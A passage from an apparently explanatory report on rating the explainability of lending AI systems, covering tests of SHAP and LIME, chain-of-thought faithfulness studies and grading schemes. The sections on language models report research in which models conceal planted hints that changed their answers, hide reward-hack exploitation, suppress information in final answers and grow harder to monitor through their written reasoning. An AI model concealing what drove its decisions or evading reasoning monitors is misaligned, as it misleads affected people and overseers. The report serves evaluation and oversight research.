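There is less evidence on how well explanation methods work for text. LATEC excludes text because language needs its own methods and metrics. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small tests with known answers, includes one text test, where a good explanation method should pick out a trigger planted in the text.

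The table gives representative results. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model and data | Metric | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Three model types with F1 scores (a measure of predictive performance) of 70–75%; cases all three got right | Faithfulness estimate, higher is better | Feature ablation 0.905; Kernel SHAP 0.450; LIME 0.196 |
| Pereira and colleagues | The same | Average sensitivity, lower is better | Feature ablation 0.134; LIME 0.170; Kernel SHAP 1.110 |
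| *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* | Similarly accurate models; house prices | Rank correlation, higher is better | LIME 0.711; SHAP 0.626; random about 0 |
| *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* | Similarly accurate models; wine quality | Rank correlation, higher is better | LIME 0.313; SHAP 0.290; random about 0 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Logistic regression; home-equity loans | Agreement on top inputs, higher is better | Gradients 1.000; LIME 0.910; SHAP 0.195; random 0.149 |
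| *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* | ResNet50; ImageNet | Faithfulness, higher is better | Ra-NEM 0.607; RISE 0.568; Grad-CAM++ 0.484; Gradient SHAP 0.389 |

### High scores for bad explanations

Doubts about heat maps predate these benchmarks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues applied the randomised-weights test described earlier to popular methods. Some, including guided backpropagation, failed because their heat maps hardly changed.

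Not all later benchmarks check whether explanations change when the model's weights are randomised. None of LATEC's 20 metrics does, so guided backpropagation still ranked near the middle for faithfulness on its images. Metrics that do randomise the weights can also mislead. In the satellite study, explanations made of random numbers got the top score on one such metric, 0.97, because they differ every time, whether or not the model has changed.

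*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes a deliberately wrong heat map called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics. A vendor that chooses its own metric could therefore report an excellent score for a worthless explainer, which is a good reason to have someone else choose it.

### Disagreement about one prediction

Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem. They compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. With B's eight inputs, two charts would have a correlation of exactly 0.5 if their rankings were the same except that the first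 and fifth inputs, the second and fourth, and the last two were swapped. The main reason for an applicant's refusal in one chart would then rank fifth in the other.

*XALIGN* (2026) applied LIME and two versions of SHAP to a German credit dataset. All three methods showed similar patterns for the length of the loan, its amount and the state of the applicant's current account. For some other values they differed on how much an input mattered, or even on the direction of its effect, so that one method counted a fact in the applicant's favour and another counted it against her. *XALIGN* treats such conflicts as a warning to investigate before relying on the explanation.

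Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions and can differ even when both are faithful, as the job and savings example shows. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed". They cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that some disagreement is unavoidable.

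That doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her, even if it is mathematically sound. Bove and colleagues also warn that someone could pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. For example, if LIME ranked age first among the reasons for refusing a pensioner and SHAP ranked savings first, a lender with both tools could show him the SHAP chart. The lender should therefore choose one explainer and its settings in advance and use them for every applicant.

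A single explainer can also give different explanations for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran Kernel SHAP five times for each applicant, changing only the 100 past cases that served as the comparison sample. With a neural network and Give Me Some Credit, a large public dataset on late payments, the main reason differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. For 67.7% of the people in the test, the main reason was not the same in all five runs. On the much smaller German credit dataset, these figures were 4.4% and 8.1%.

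For one applicant in the German data, the model estimated a 94% chance of being a bad risk in all five runs. Yet no input was among the top three reasons in more than three of those runs, and the number of existing loans ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case; for the typical applicant in that dataset, three inputs each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

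Measuring only how far the scores move between runs can hide changes in the order of the inputs. Hwang and colleagues found that almost no pair of runs crossed their threshold for a large change in scores. But when several inputs have similar scores, a small change is enough to reorder them, and applicants pay attention to the order.

### The effect of models and settings

The same explanation method can score very differently on two models. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, a basic gradient method scored 0.396 on ResNet50 and 0.158 on ConvNeXt, a newer network, with the same kind of photographs.

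*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models whose predictions agreed and found that the attributions still depended on the class of model. This need not be a fault in SHAP. One model might refuse an applicant because of her debts and another because of her recent credit applications, and a faithful explainer should report the difference. For B's vendor, a test of SHAP on last year's random forest therefore shows little about SHAP on this year's boosted trees, even if both models approve the same people.

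A smaller change of model had a smaller effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* averages its house-price and wine results over sets of models that performed about equally well. Across the models, SHAP's faithfulness ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 for house prices and from 0.20 to 0.35 for wine. A vendor that retrains B every quarter might expect its faithfulness score to shift by similar amounts, and on difficult data the shifts could be large enough to change how B compares with a rival.

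The comparison sample is one of the most important settings. When Hwang and colleagues increased it from 100 to 1,600 past cases on Give Me Some Credit, the share of paired runs with different top-three inputs fell from 49% to 19%. When they instead replaced the random sample with 100 typical profiles, each standing for a cluster of similar people, the runs agreed much better with one another. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons, the top three inputs differed from those SHAP gave using all the training data. If a label reported only stability, the typical profiles would appear to be the best setting.

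B's vendor can largely avoid the problem because B's eight inputs form only 256 combinations, and Kernel SHAP can calculate all of them. Hwang and colleagues did this for a medical dataset with eight inputs, and when they also used all 313 training cases for comparison, the disagreement between runs rounded to zero. Another version, TreeSHAP, works directly from the structure of the trees. Either method would remove the random variation but wouldn't show that the chart is faithful.

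The software used to compute explanations can also affect how well they score. Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in a popular explanation library by running their small tests on it. Each test checks one kind of behaviour, such as an input whose effect depends on another input, using a hand-built model for which the right attributions are known. B's vendor could use the interaction test, because missed payments and debt reinforce each other in B.

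### Whether high scores help people

An explanation method may score highly and still not help the people who read its explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared automatic scores with how much heat maps helped people predict an image classifier's decisions. Deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric all poorly predicted how much the heat maps helped. The heat maps were useful on two datasets, but on ImageNet no method did better than showing people no explanation.

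The same work offers a plausible reason. On ImageNet, the heat maps highlighted more similar regions for the two classes than they did on the other datasets. If a map marks the face of both a husky and a malamute, it may correctly show which region the classifier used, but it doesn't show which features of the face separated the breeds. B's chart could have the same weakness if it put income at the top for nearly everyone.

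Explanations can do better when a model has an obvious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, but only three did afterwards. LIME can therefore help trained people spot a bad shortcut, though few faults in a loan model would be as easy to see as this one.

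*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better. Results were mixed in the 25 papers that tested understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's output. About half of the studies of trust found that explanations increased it. A lender that asked applicants only whether B's chart was clear would measure their feeling of understanding, the outcome on which explanations do best.

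Showing that explanations lead to better decisions is harder still. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people accepted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. This helps when the model is right, but it also leads people to accept the model's mistakes. In the earlier experiments on apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its mistake about the third bathroom, even though the weights were an entirely faithful explanation.

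Ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which studies whether language models can judge explanations, reports ratings for SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals. SHAP received the highest rating for faithfulness and LIME the lowest, although LIME measured as more faithful than SHAP on both datasets in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. DiCE also rated far below SHAP for faithfulness. But anyone can check a counterfactual by entering the changed application and seeing whether the decision changes, so a low rating for one that works reflects how it looks. DiCE rated highest for helping people act, which better fits the purpose of counterfactuals.

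Results from user studies are as hard to compare as automatic scores. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found a lack of validated and standardised measures. B's label therefore has to describe the test with applicants as well as give its result.

### What System B's label has to state

B's vendor can make a few claims about SHAP in general, for example that its exact values and the base value always add up to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey explain that such a property is a theorem about the method and needs no test on a particular dataset. The vendor can put it in the explainer's card, along with the kinds of model the explainer supports.

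A faithfulness or stability score belongs to a particular combination of explainer, model, data and settings. "SHAP: 83% faithful" would be meaningless on a label, in the same way that a fuel consumption figure for "petrol engines" would be. Auditors have begun to work with smaller units. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) gives a score to each pairing of explainer and model, using the same data for all of them. B's label needs at least that much detail, and the settings as well. With fictional figures, the entry might read:

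The chart shows the real main reason in 71–83% of test cases, and the lowest result for any age group is 66%. Always naming missed payments would score 58%. The same three inputs came top in 91% of repeat runs. These results are for System B version 2.1, explained by Kernel SHAP with a random sample of 100 past applicants. The vendor tested 1,000 applications from other lenders in May 2026, but the chart has not been tested on this lender's applicants.

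The last line is there because the data had a large effect on scores in the benchmarks. If the vendor tested mostly on mortgage applicants and the lender offers small loans to students, income and savings will vary differently and the 71–83% may not hold. The lender could ask the vendor to repeat the test on 1,000 of the lender's own past applications, which would take little work once the code exists.

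The results should expire when the vendor retrains B, switches to another version of SHAP or changes the comparison sample. They should also expire when the vendor changes how B represents an input, because *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* treats SHAP's sensitivity to such changes as established. For example, replacing exact ages with bands such as 30–39 might reorder SHAP's bars while hardly affecting B's predictions.

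For the same reasons, the lender shouldn't choose between B and a rival by comparing scores that each vendor measured on its own data. A gap between the scores would be evidence about the products only if both vendors used the same past applications, metric and replacement values.

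## Labelling language models

The tests behind System B's label need a separate explainer. System C, the language model that writes its own reasons, doesn't have one. Both systems are classed as "not directly interpretable", so the class doesn't help the lender choose between them. System C would stay in that class even if most of its neurons turned out to have a clear meaning.

C is also harder to characterise than B because it can do many tasks. B only estimates the chance of default, so its vendor can test it on 1,000 past applications and get a fair idea of how it behaves. The lender could use C to decide on loans, answer complaints, summarise bank statements and translate letters. Evidence about C's reasons in one task is weak evidence about its reasons in the others, so a label for C has to describe one use of the model. The entries proposed below cover only loan decisions.

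### Reasons, reasoning, summaries and citations

In the version the lender saw, C gives its decision before its reasons. A language model produces text in order, with each word depending on the words before it, so a reason that comes after the decision cannot have influenced the decision. The reason may still be true, but the way the model works does not guarantee this.

Some language models, called reasoning models, write at length before they answer, producing text known as a chain of thought. Because this text comes before the answer, it can affect the answer, which makes it better evidence of the model's reasons than an explanation written afterwards. It is still an incomplete record, because the model does a great deal of computation for every word and the text may leave out the deciding factor.

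Many providers show customers only a summary of this reasoning, which another model may have written. A five-line summary of three pages of reasoning could easily omit a single mention of the applicant's age, and the lender could not check the original.

Cited sources also let people check a decision. Suppose C refuses the woman with three missed payments and cites rule 4.2 of the lender's credit policy, which excludes anyone with more than two. The loan officer can look up the rule and confirm that it applies, and the applicant can contest it. But the citation doesn't show that C used the rule, because C could have refused her for some other reason and still cited it.

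A label should therefore name the kind of text in plain words. The label "Shows its reasoning" would be misleading for C, which shows only reasons written afterwards.

### Testing explanations with a hint

Nobody knows the true reasons for C's decisions, so researchers introduce a reason they can check for. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a line claiming that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation would mention it. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the hint.

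C's vendor could take 1,000 past applications that C approved and run them again with a note from a branch manager who would rather refuse them. Suppose C now refuses 200 of them and mentions the note in 60 of its explanations. The disclosure rate is 60 ÷ 200 = 30%. C explains the other 140 refusals with reasons such as a short credit history, which most readers would believe. The 800 unchanged decisions don't count, because the note had no visible effect on them. (These figures are fictional, as are all those for C below.)

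The rate can mislead if the number of changed decisions isn't shown with it. Suppose the same note changes only 40 of a rival system's decisions, and the rival mentions the note in 8 of them. Its disclosure rate is lower, at 20%, but only 32 of its 1,000 applicants would get a refusal with a hidden cause, compared with 140 of C's.

The test also covers only the influences a tester thought to insert. The ones that matter most in lending, such as an applicant's age or nationality, may already be in the file. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some of the 200 changes may be due to chance. The vendor should therefore also run the files twice without the note. An explanation can also mention the note and be wrong about everything else.

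An explanation that omits the hint is harder to interpret. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that many such explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their tests on three small language models, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers omitted the hint. They then replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the explanations that had omitted the hint passed this second test.

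Zaman and Srivastava also tested the models over repeated attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Repetition alone accounts for some of any such increase. A model that mentions a hint in 30% of its explanations would mention it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata, so repetition alone doesn't fully explain the results.

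The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations matters to researchers who want to know whether written reasoning is worth studying, but much less to a refused applicant. If the one explanation she gets leaves out the manager's note, she can't contest the note, so a label should count the omission as a failure.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises and extends. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard test collections. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is honest. Further training that rewarded correct answers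 raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, had a rate of 74.8% in Young's, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young lists more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention and possible updates to the model as likely explanations, so the higher rates don't show that models disclose more than they did in 2025.

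How often a model mentioned the hint depended little on its size but heavily on the kind of hint. Models mentioned a hint from a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. They were least likely to mention a hint claiming that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, doing so in 35.5% of cases. A lender could easily create that situation by accident. If a refused applicant reapplies and her file contains C's first decision, C might refuse her again because of it and give other reasons.

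Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, a lender that shows applicants only the final answer cannot rely on a rate the vendor measured on the reasoning.

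Different methods can produce different rates from the same texts. In Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a search for set phrases found mentions of the hint in 74.4% of the 10,276 cases. When a panel of three language models checked the cases that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, which gave the 69.7% above. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the search and panel, but seventh with Claude as the judge. The results differed most for the professor's opinion (97.3% with the search and panel, 53.9% with Claude), because many explanations mentioned the professor without treating the opinion as a reason. Young recommends reporting a range across several methods. C's label might then give 24–35% instead of 30%.

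### When models need less written reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Wang and colleagues, examined two indirect signs of how well an overseer can monitor a model by reading its reasoning: how well the model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes also improved it. Training by reward and training on text from other models could both increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these signs imperfect but expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models become more intelligent.

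Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had published the more reassuring finding that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse with more training after the initial stage. This later training includes many methods, which may have different effects, so the lender can't infer from either study how C's model behaves. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

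These findings apply especially to a loan form with eight inputs, which is an easy problem for a current model. If C can decide without writing anything, a page of sensible reasoning may have had no effect on its decision. To justify a better entry on the label, the vendor would therefore have to both move C's reasons ahead of its decision and show that changing the reasoning changes the decision.

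### System cards and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A buyer can learn more about the model inside C from its system card, a long report by the model's provider on its abilities, risks and safeguards. Some system cards include tests of the model's written reasoning. For example, OpenAI's card for its model Astra reported that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had about theirs. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how much a model's reasoning reveals. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes this property in a filing to the European Commission's AI Office.

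These tests measure whether an overseer could detect misbehaviour, which is useful to people who supervise AI agents. They don't show how often a refused loan applicant would get the real reason for the decision. Each provider also chooses the tests for its own card, so a buyer may not be able to compare two cards.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids that problem by applying the same 100 indicators to every company. Each indicator is a piece of information a company should disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the resources behind their main models, the models themselves and how the models are used. Seven companies submitted reports and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The researchers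 then scored the information and gave companies a chance to clarify it.

Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data or their models' risks. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies. However, most of the companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, and Meta's score halved.

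The index measures transparency, not explainability. A company earns a point by publishing a fact, flattering or not, so even a perfect score would not show how well anyone can understand a model's decisions. Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually publish results on their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. A system card that reports a good result for written reasoning might also lack that detail.

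C's label could include the provider's index score as background, but the score wouldn't help the lender compare two products from the same provider. It may also be out of date, since the 2025 edition assessed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

### What a label could state about System C

C's vendor can still measure several useful things without looking inside the model. All the results in this table are fictional.

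| Field | Entry for System C |
|---|---|
| Use | Decides on personal loans; no tests on other tasks |
| Model | A language model; a person cannot follow a decision from its structure |
| Source of explanation | The same model, which writes its reasons after the decision |
| Accuracy of stated facts | In 93 of 100 explanations, every statement about the applicant matched the file |
| Effect of stated reasons | In 64% of 500 refusals, removing the first stated problem led to approval; always removing missed payments did so in 41% |
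| Hidden influences, note in the application | The note changed 200 of 1,000 decisions; the explanation mentioned it in 60 (30%) |
| Hidden influences, note in a retrieved document | The note changed 150 of 1,000 decisions; the explanation mentioned it in 18 (12%) |
| Stability | The first stated reason was the same in 78% of repeat runs |
| Version | Model version 4.1, medium reasoning effort, with access to credit reports and emails |

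The check of stated facts would catch errors like the one in C's first refusal, which mentioned strain on the applicant's household budget. The form has no question about household spending, so the remark had no basis. Any loan officer could do this check using only the file. However, an explanation can pass it and still leave out the real reason.

To check one of C's stated reasons, the vendor changes the fact it was based on and runs the application again. If the reason was missed payments, for example, the vendor sets them to zero. This resembles the deletion test for B's bar chart and has a similar weakness. A second refusal doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, because the applicant's debts alone might have been enough for a refusal. The 41% is a simple comparison like the one in B's entry.

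These entries would support a sentence such as "gives written reasons, which may omit what decided the case", but not "explains every decision", even though C always produces a paragraph.

The results could be wrong for a new version of the model. In Young's tests, Qwen3.5-27B's disclosure rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of QwQ-32B, from the same family, and two DeepSeek models differed by 15 points. A provider may update the model behind C without renaming the product, so C's results, like B's, should expire when the version changes.

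A model's settings can also affect how often its reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model followed a planted cue without saying so in its reasoning. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high reduced that share by 5 to 12 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its two settings.

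The same study is why hidden influences have two separate entries. Gema and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and checked whether the models tailored their answers to it. The same words arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an email search. When an answer followed the preference, the reasoning was less likely to state this if the information had come through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points across the 15 models. The models also disclosed less when they had to work out the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a plain summary.

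Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information was not a reliable remedy. It narrowed the disclosure gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about users' messages.

C would get credit reports and old emails through tools, so a vendor that planted its notes only in the application form would probably report too high a rate. If the lender later connected C to another database, even a careful test would no longer cover everything C reads.

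The lender could avoid most of these problems by using System A, the scorecard, to make the decision and C only to turn the result into a letter. The officer could then check every reason in the letter against the points table, and the label could show A's class for the decision and how often C's letters matched the table.

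## How measurements become a grade

So far, the fictional results for System B, the 400 boosted trees with an added explainer, are percentages. A lender comparing several products might prefer a grade, shown as a letter or a row of squares. That requires rules for converting results such as 91% stability, or 31 applicants out of 50, into a grade. No published scheme yet does this for the measured quality of explanations, but four schemes for related properties contain most of the rules it would need.

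### From values to letters

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposed a label modelled on the energy label, with separate ratings for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. The ratings don't depend on the risk of the application, so a system would have the same transparency rating whether it recommended films or decided on loans. To judge whether that rating is good enough, a buyer or regulator uses a separate matrix to classify the application by how much harm the system could do and how much people depend on its decisions. The five classes range from applications that require no ethical checks to those where nobody should use automated decisions at all.

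VDE then published a detailed version as VDE SPEC 90012. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) breaks each value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which describe what an assessor might find. Transparency has four criteria and twelve indicators.

| Criterion | What the indicators ask |
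|---|---|
| Documentation of data sets | Did the vendor document where the data came from? Did it analyse and document their characteristics? |
| Documentation of operation | Did the vendor document the AI system, such as its architecture and inputs? Did it document the whole application, such as its hardware and training method? |
| Intelligibility | Did the vendor choose the most intelligible model that could do the job? How explainable is the system? Does the interface inform its users? Do the explanations inform the people affected? |
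| Accessibility | Who can see the system, the data sets, the documentation and the list of inputs? |

Each observable has a letter from A to G. For the question of how explainable the system is, they are, in shortened form:

| Letter | Observable |
|---|---|
| A | An interface gives details of the system and its decisions, and a person can understand the system as a whole |
| B | The same interface, but a person can understand only single decisions |
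| C | The same interface, which shows the most relevant inputs and roughly how they interact |
| D | Only experts can use or understand the explanations, after the fact |
| E | Experts must first adapt the explanation method to the model |
| F | The model is comprehensible only in theory |
| G | No known way to interpret the model |

System A, the scorecard, would get a grade of A. System B's bar chart best fits grade C, although it doesn't show how inputs interact. The vendor of System C, the language model that writes its own reasons, could try to claim a grade of B because the system gives reasons for every decision. A strict assessor might reply that those may not be the real reasons, but the scale doesn't include a test that would settle the argument.

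The indicator for people affected by decisions has a similar gap. A vendor earns the top letter by basing its explanations on feedback from those people, for instance by testing the explanations with them. The vendor could earn the same letter whether 31 of 50 applicants in a test understood the chart or only 5 did, as long as it used their comments.

To combine the letters, the assessor converts them to scores from 0 for A to 6 for G, averages the scores within each criterion, rounds the result and converts it back to a letter. In Hauschke and Hildebrandt's example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1, so the criterion gets a B. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to get the letter for the whole value.

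Anchor indicators can override the average. A negative anchor is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the whole criterion an A. An assessor may leave out a skippable indicator that doesn't apply and average the rest. If a product has several parts with different letters, such as two data sets, the worst letter counts.

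Suppose system B's vendor never compared its trees with a simpler model (G, or 6), got a C for the bar chart (2), designed the loan officers' screen without consulting them (C, or 2), and improved the chart after testing it on a cross-section of applicants (A, or 0). The average for intelligibility is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, which rounds to 3, a D. If system B also has a B for each of the two kinds of documentation and a C for accessibility, its transparency score is (1 + 1 + 3 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.75, which rounds to 2, a C.

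A product with perfect documentation, full access and a G on all four indicators of intelligibility scores (0 + 0 + 6 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.5. This also rounds to 2, so the product gets a C, as B does, even though nobody can explain it. Anchors wouldn't prevent this, because they work only within a criterion. The result is defensible if transparency means the availability of information, but it would badly mislead a lender who took the letter as a grade for explainability. That lender should ask for the letter for intelligibility instead.

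### Levels for different readers

The engineering association IEEE does not use a single grade in its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped write the draft and describe it in *IEEE P7001*. The draft has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each level is a requirement, and the assessor checks only whether the system demonstrably meets it.

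The table below lists the levels for end users from the draft's simplified version for robots. The last column applies them to a loan officer using B.

| Level | Requirement for a robot | Equivalent for System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A guide to how B estimates the chance of default |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A demonstration with invented applicants |
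| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The bar chart |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A screen on which the officer changes an input and sees the new estimate |
| 5 | No definition in the 2021 description | An explanation that keeps adapting to the officer's needs |

The entry for B at level 5 follows a later summary of the standard in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). The end-user levels are not cumulative, so B could meet levels 1 and 3 without offering a simulation. But for accident investigators, each level builds on the one below, from a simple recording of events to a log of the reasons for the robot's decisions and tools for visualising it.

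The outcome is a list of levels with the evidence for each. In one of the drafters' examples, a fictional robot teddy bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an interactive guide. For the general public it reaches only level 1, which it meets by announcing that it is a robot when it wakes up. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading. The levels a system should reach depend on the harm it could do, and they recommend setting them through an ethical risk assessment.

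More recent work on generative AI supports separate scales. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) argues that no single standard can serve everyone who uses these general-purpose tools, and that policy should aim to give different groups access in different ways. This supports stating on the label which reader each grade is for. It doesn't rule out a short label for one kind of reader and one use, such as applicants for personal loans.

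A system's level depends more on whether it can answer questions than on how good its answers are. C can chat, so it could answer both "why?" and "what if?" and reach level 4, while B without its extra screen would stop at level 3. The levels include no test of faithfulness, although an assessor could refuse to count C's answers because the draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of a decision.

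Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet partly to fill this gap. Despite its name, it contains no scores. The assessor ticks boxes and picks from short lists under several headings:

- Basic information: access to the source code, the training data, the developers and trusted experts in the field.
- Veracity: whether explanations are of high or low reliability, meaning that they match the system's actual reasoning, and what the vendor did to ensure this.
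- Global explanations: how the system works, and how well.
- Local explanations: whether they are interactive, adapt to the person asking, and indicate the system's confidence and how far the explanation generalises.
- Types of question: why, why not, why this rather than that, what if, and what would have to change for a different result.
- Automation: whether the system produces explanations itself or a person has to put them together.

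Winikoff and colleagues tried the sheet on six systems. They asked ChatGPT for travel recommendations and expected it to do poorly, but it could answer many types of question. They found no information, though, on whether its explanations reflected its real reasons. In contrast, a service robot's planning program had reliable explanations that came from a log of what it had done, but its developers had to assemble them by hand. A sheet that added up ticks might have ranked ChatGPT first and hidden the lack of information about whether its explanations were reliable.

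The sheet's weakness is that it sets no threshold for "high" or "low". B's chart identifies the real main reason in 71–83% of test cases, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that is "high" or "low". One suggested check, which would at least expose bad cases, is to look for two situations where the system acts differently even though its explanation mentions only facts common to both. If C refused one applicant "because of three missed payments" but approved another who also had three, the stated reason could not be the whole explanation.

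### Guarantees and tests in care labels

The care labels developed at TU Dortmund University come closer to measurement. *Yes we care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) separates what theory guarantees about a method from what a particular piece of software does. The theory half of the label gives the method ratings from A to D for expressivity (the range of useful outputs), usability, reliability, running time and memory. Experts assign each rating using a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the method produces theoretically exact results. The other half has check marks for the guarantees that the software met in tests, and lists its measured running time, memory and energy use.

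A method usually consists of several components, and the worst component determines the rating. In the worked example, ten experts rated the parts of a Markov random field, a model of how many linked variables vary together, by majority vote. The user can choose between an exact way of calculating probabilities, called the junction tree, and a faster approximation, called loopy belief propagation. Applying the rule to the experts' component ratings gives:

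| Category | With the exact method | With the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | A | A |
| Usability | B | C |
| Reliability | A | D |
| Running time | D | B |
| Memory | D | B |

Every other component had an A for reliability, so an average would have hidden the approximation's D. The user would have seen a good grade for a method that can return wrong probabilities with no limit on the error.

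Morik and colleagues then ran both versions on artificial data with known answers. The exact method passed both reliability tests. The approximation passed on some data sets but failed on most, so it got no check mark for reliability. Both versions got check marks for time and memory because they used as much of each as the theory predicted, even though the exact method was far slower. A check mark therefore means that the software performs as the theory predicts, even if that performance is poor.

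Care labels don't grade explanations, but B's vendor could copy their division into a theory half and a test half. In the theory half, the vendor would state that exact SHAP values and the base value always add up to the model's output. In the test half, it would check that the bars add up for 1,000 applications and run the software on a small model for which the right answer is known. These checks would not replace a faithfulness score, which no theory guarantees. Morik and colleagues likewise leave accuracy out of the theory half because it depends too much on the data.

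### Grades relative to a reference

A different label from the same university grades a model against a competitor. Fischer, Jakobs and Morik (2023), in *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks*, convert each measurement into an index:

index = (model's value ÷ reference model's value)^σ

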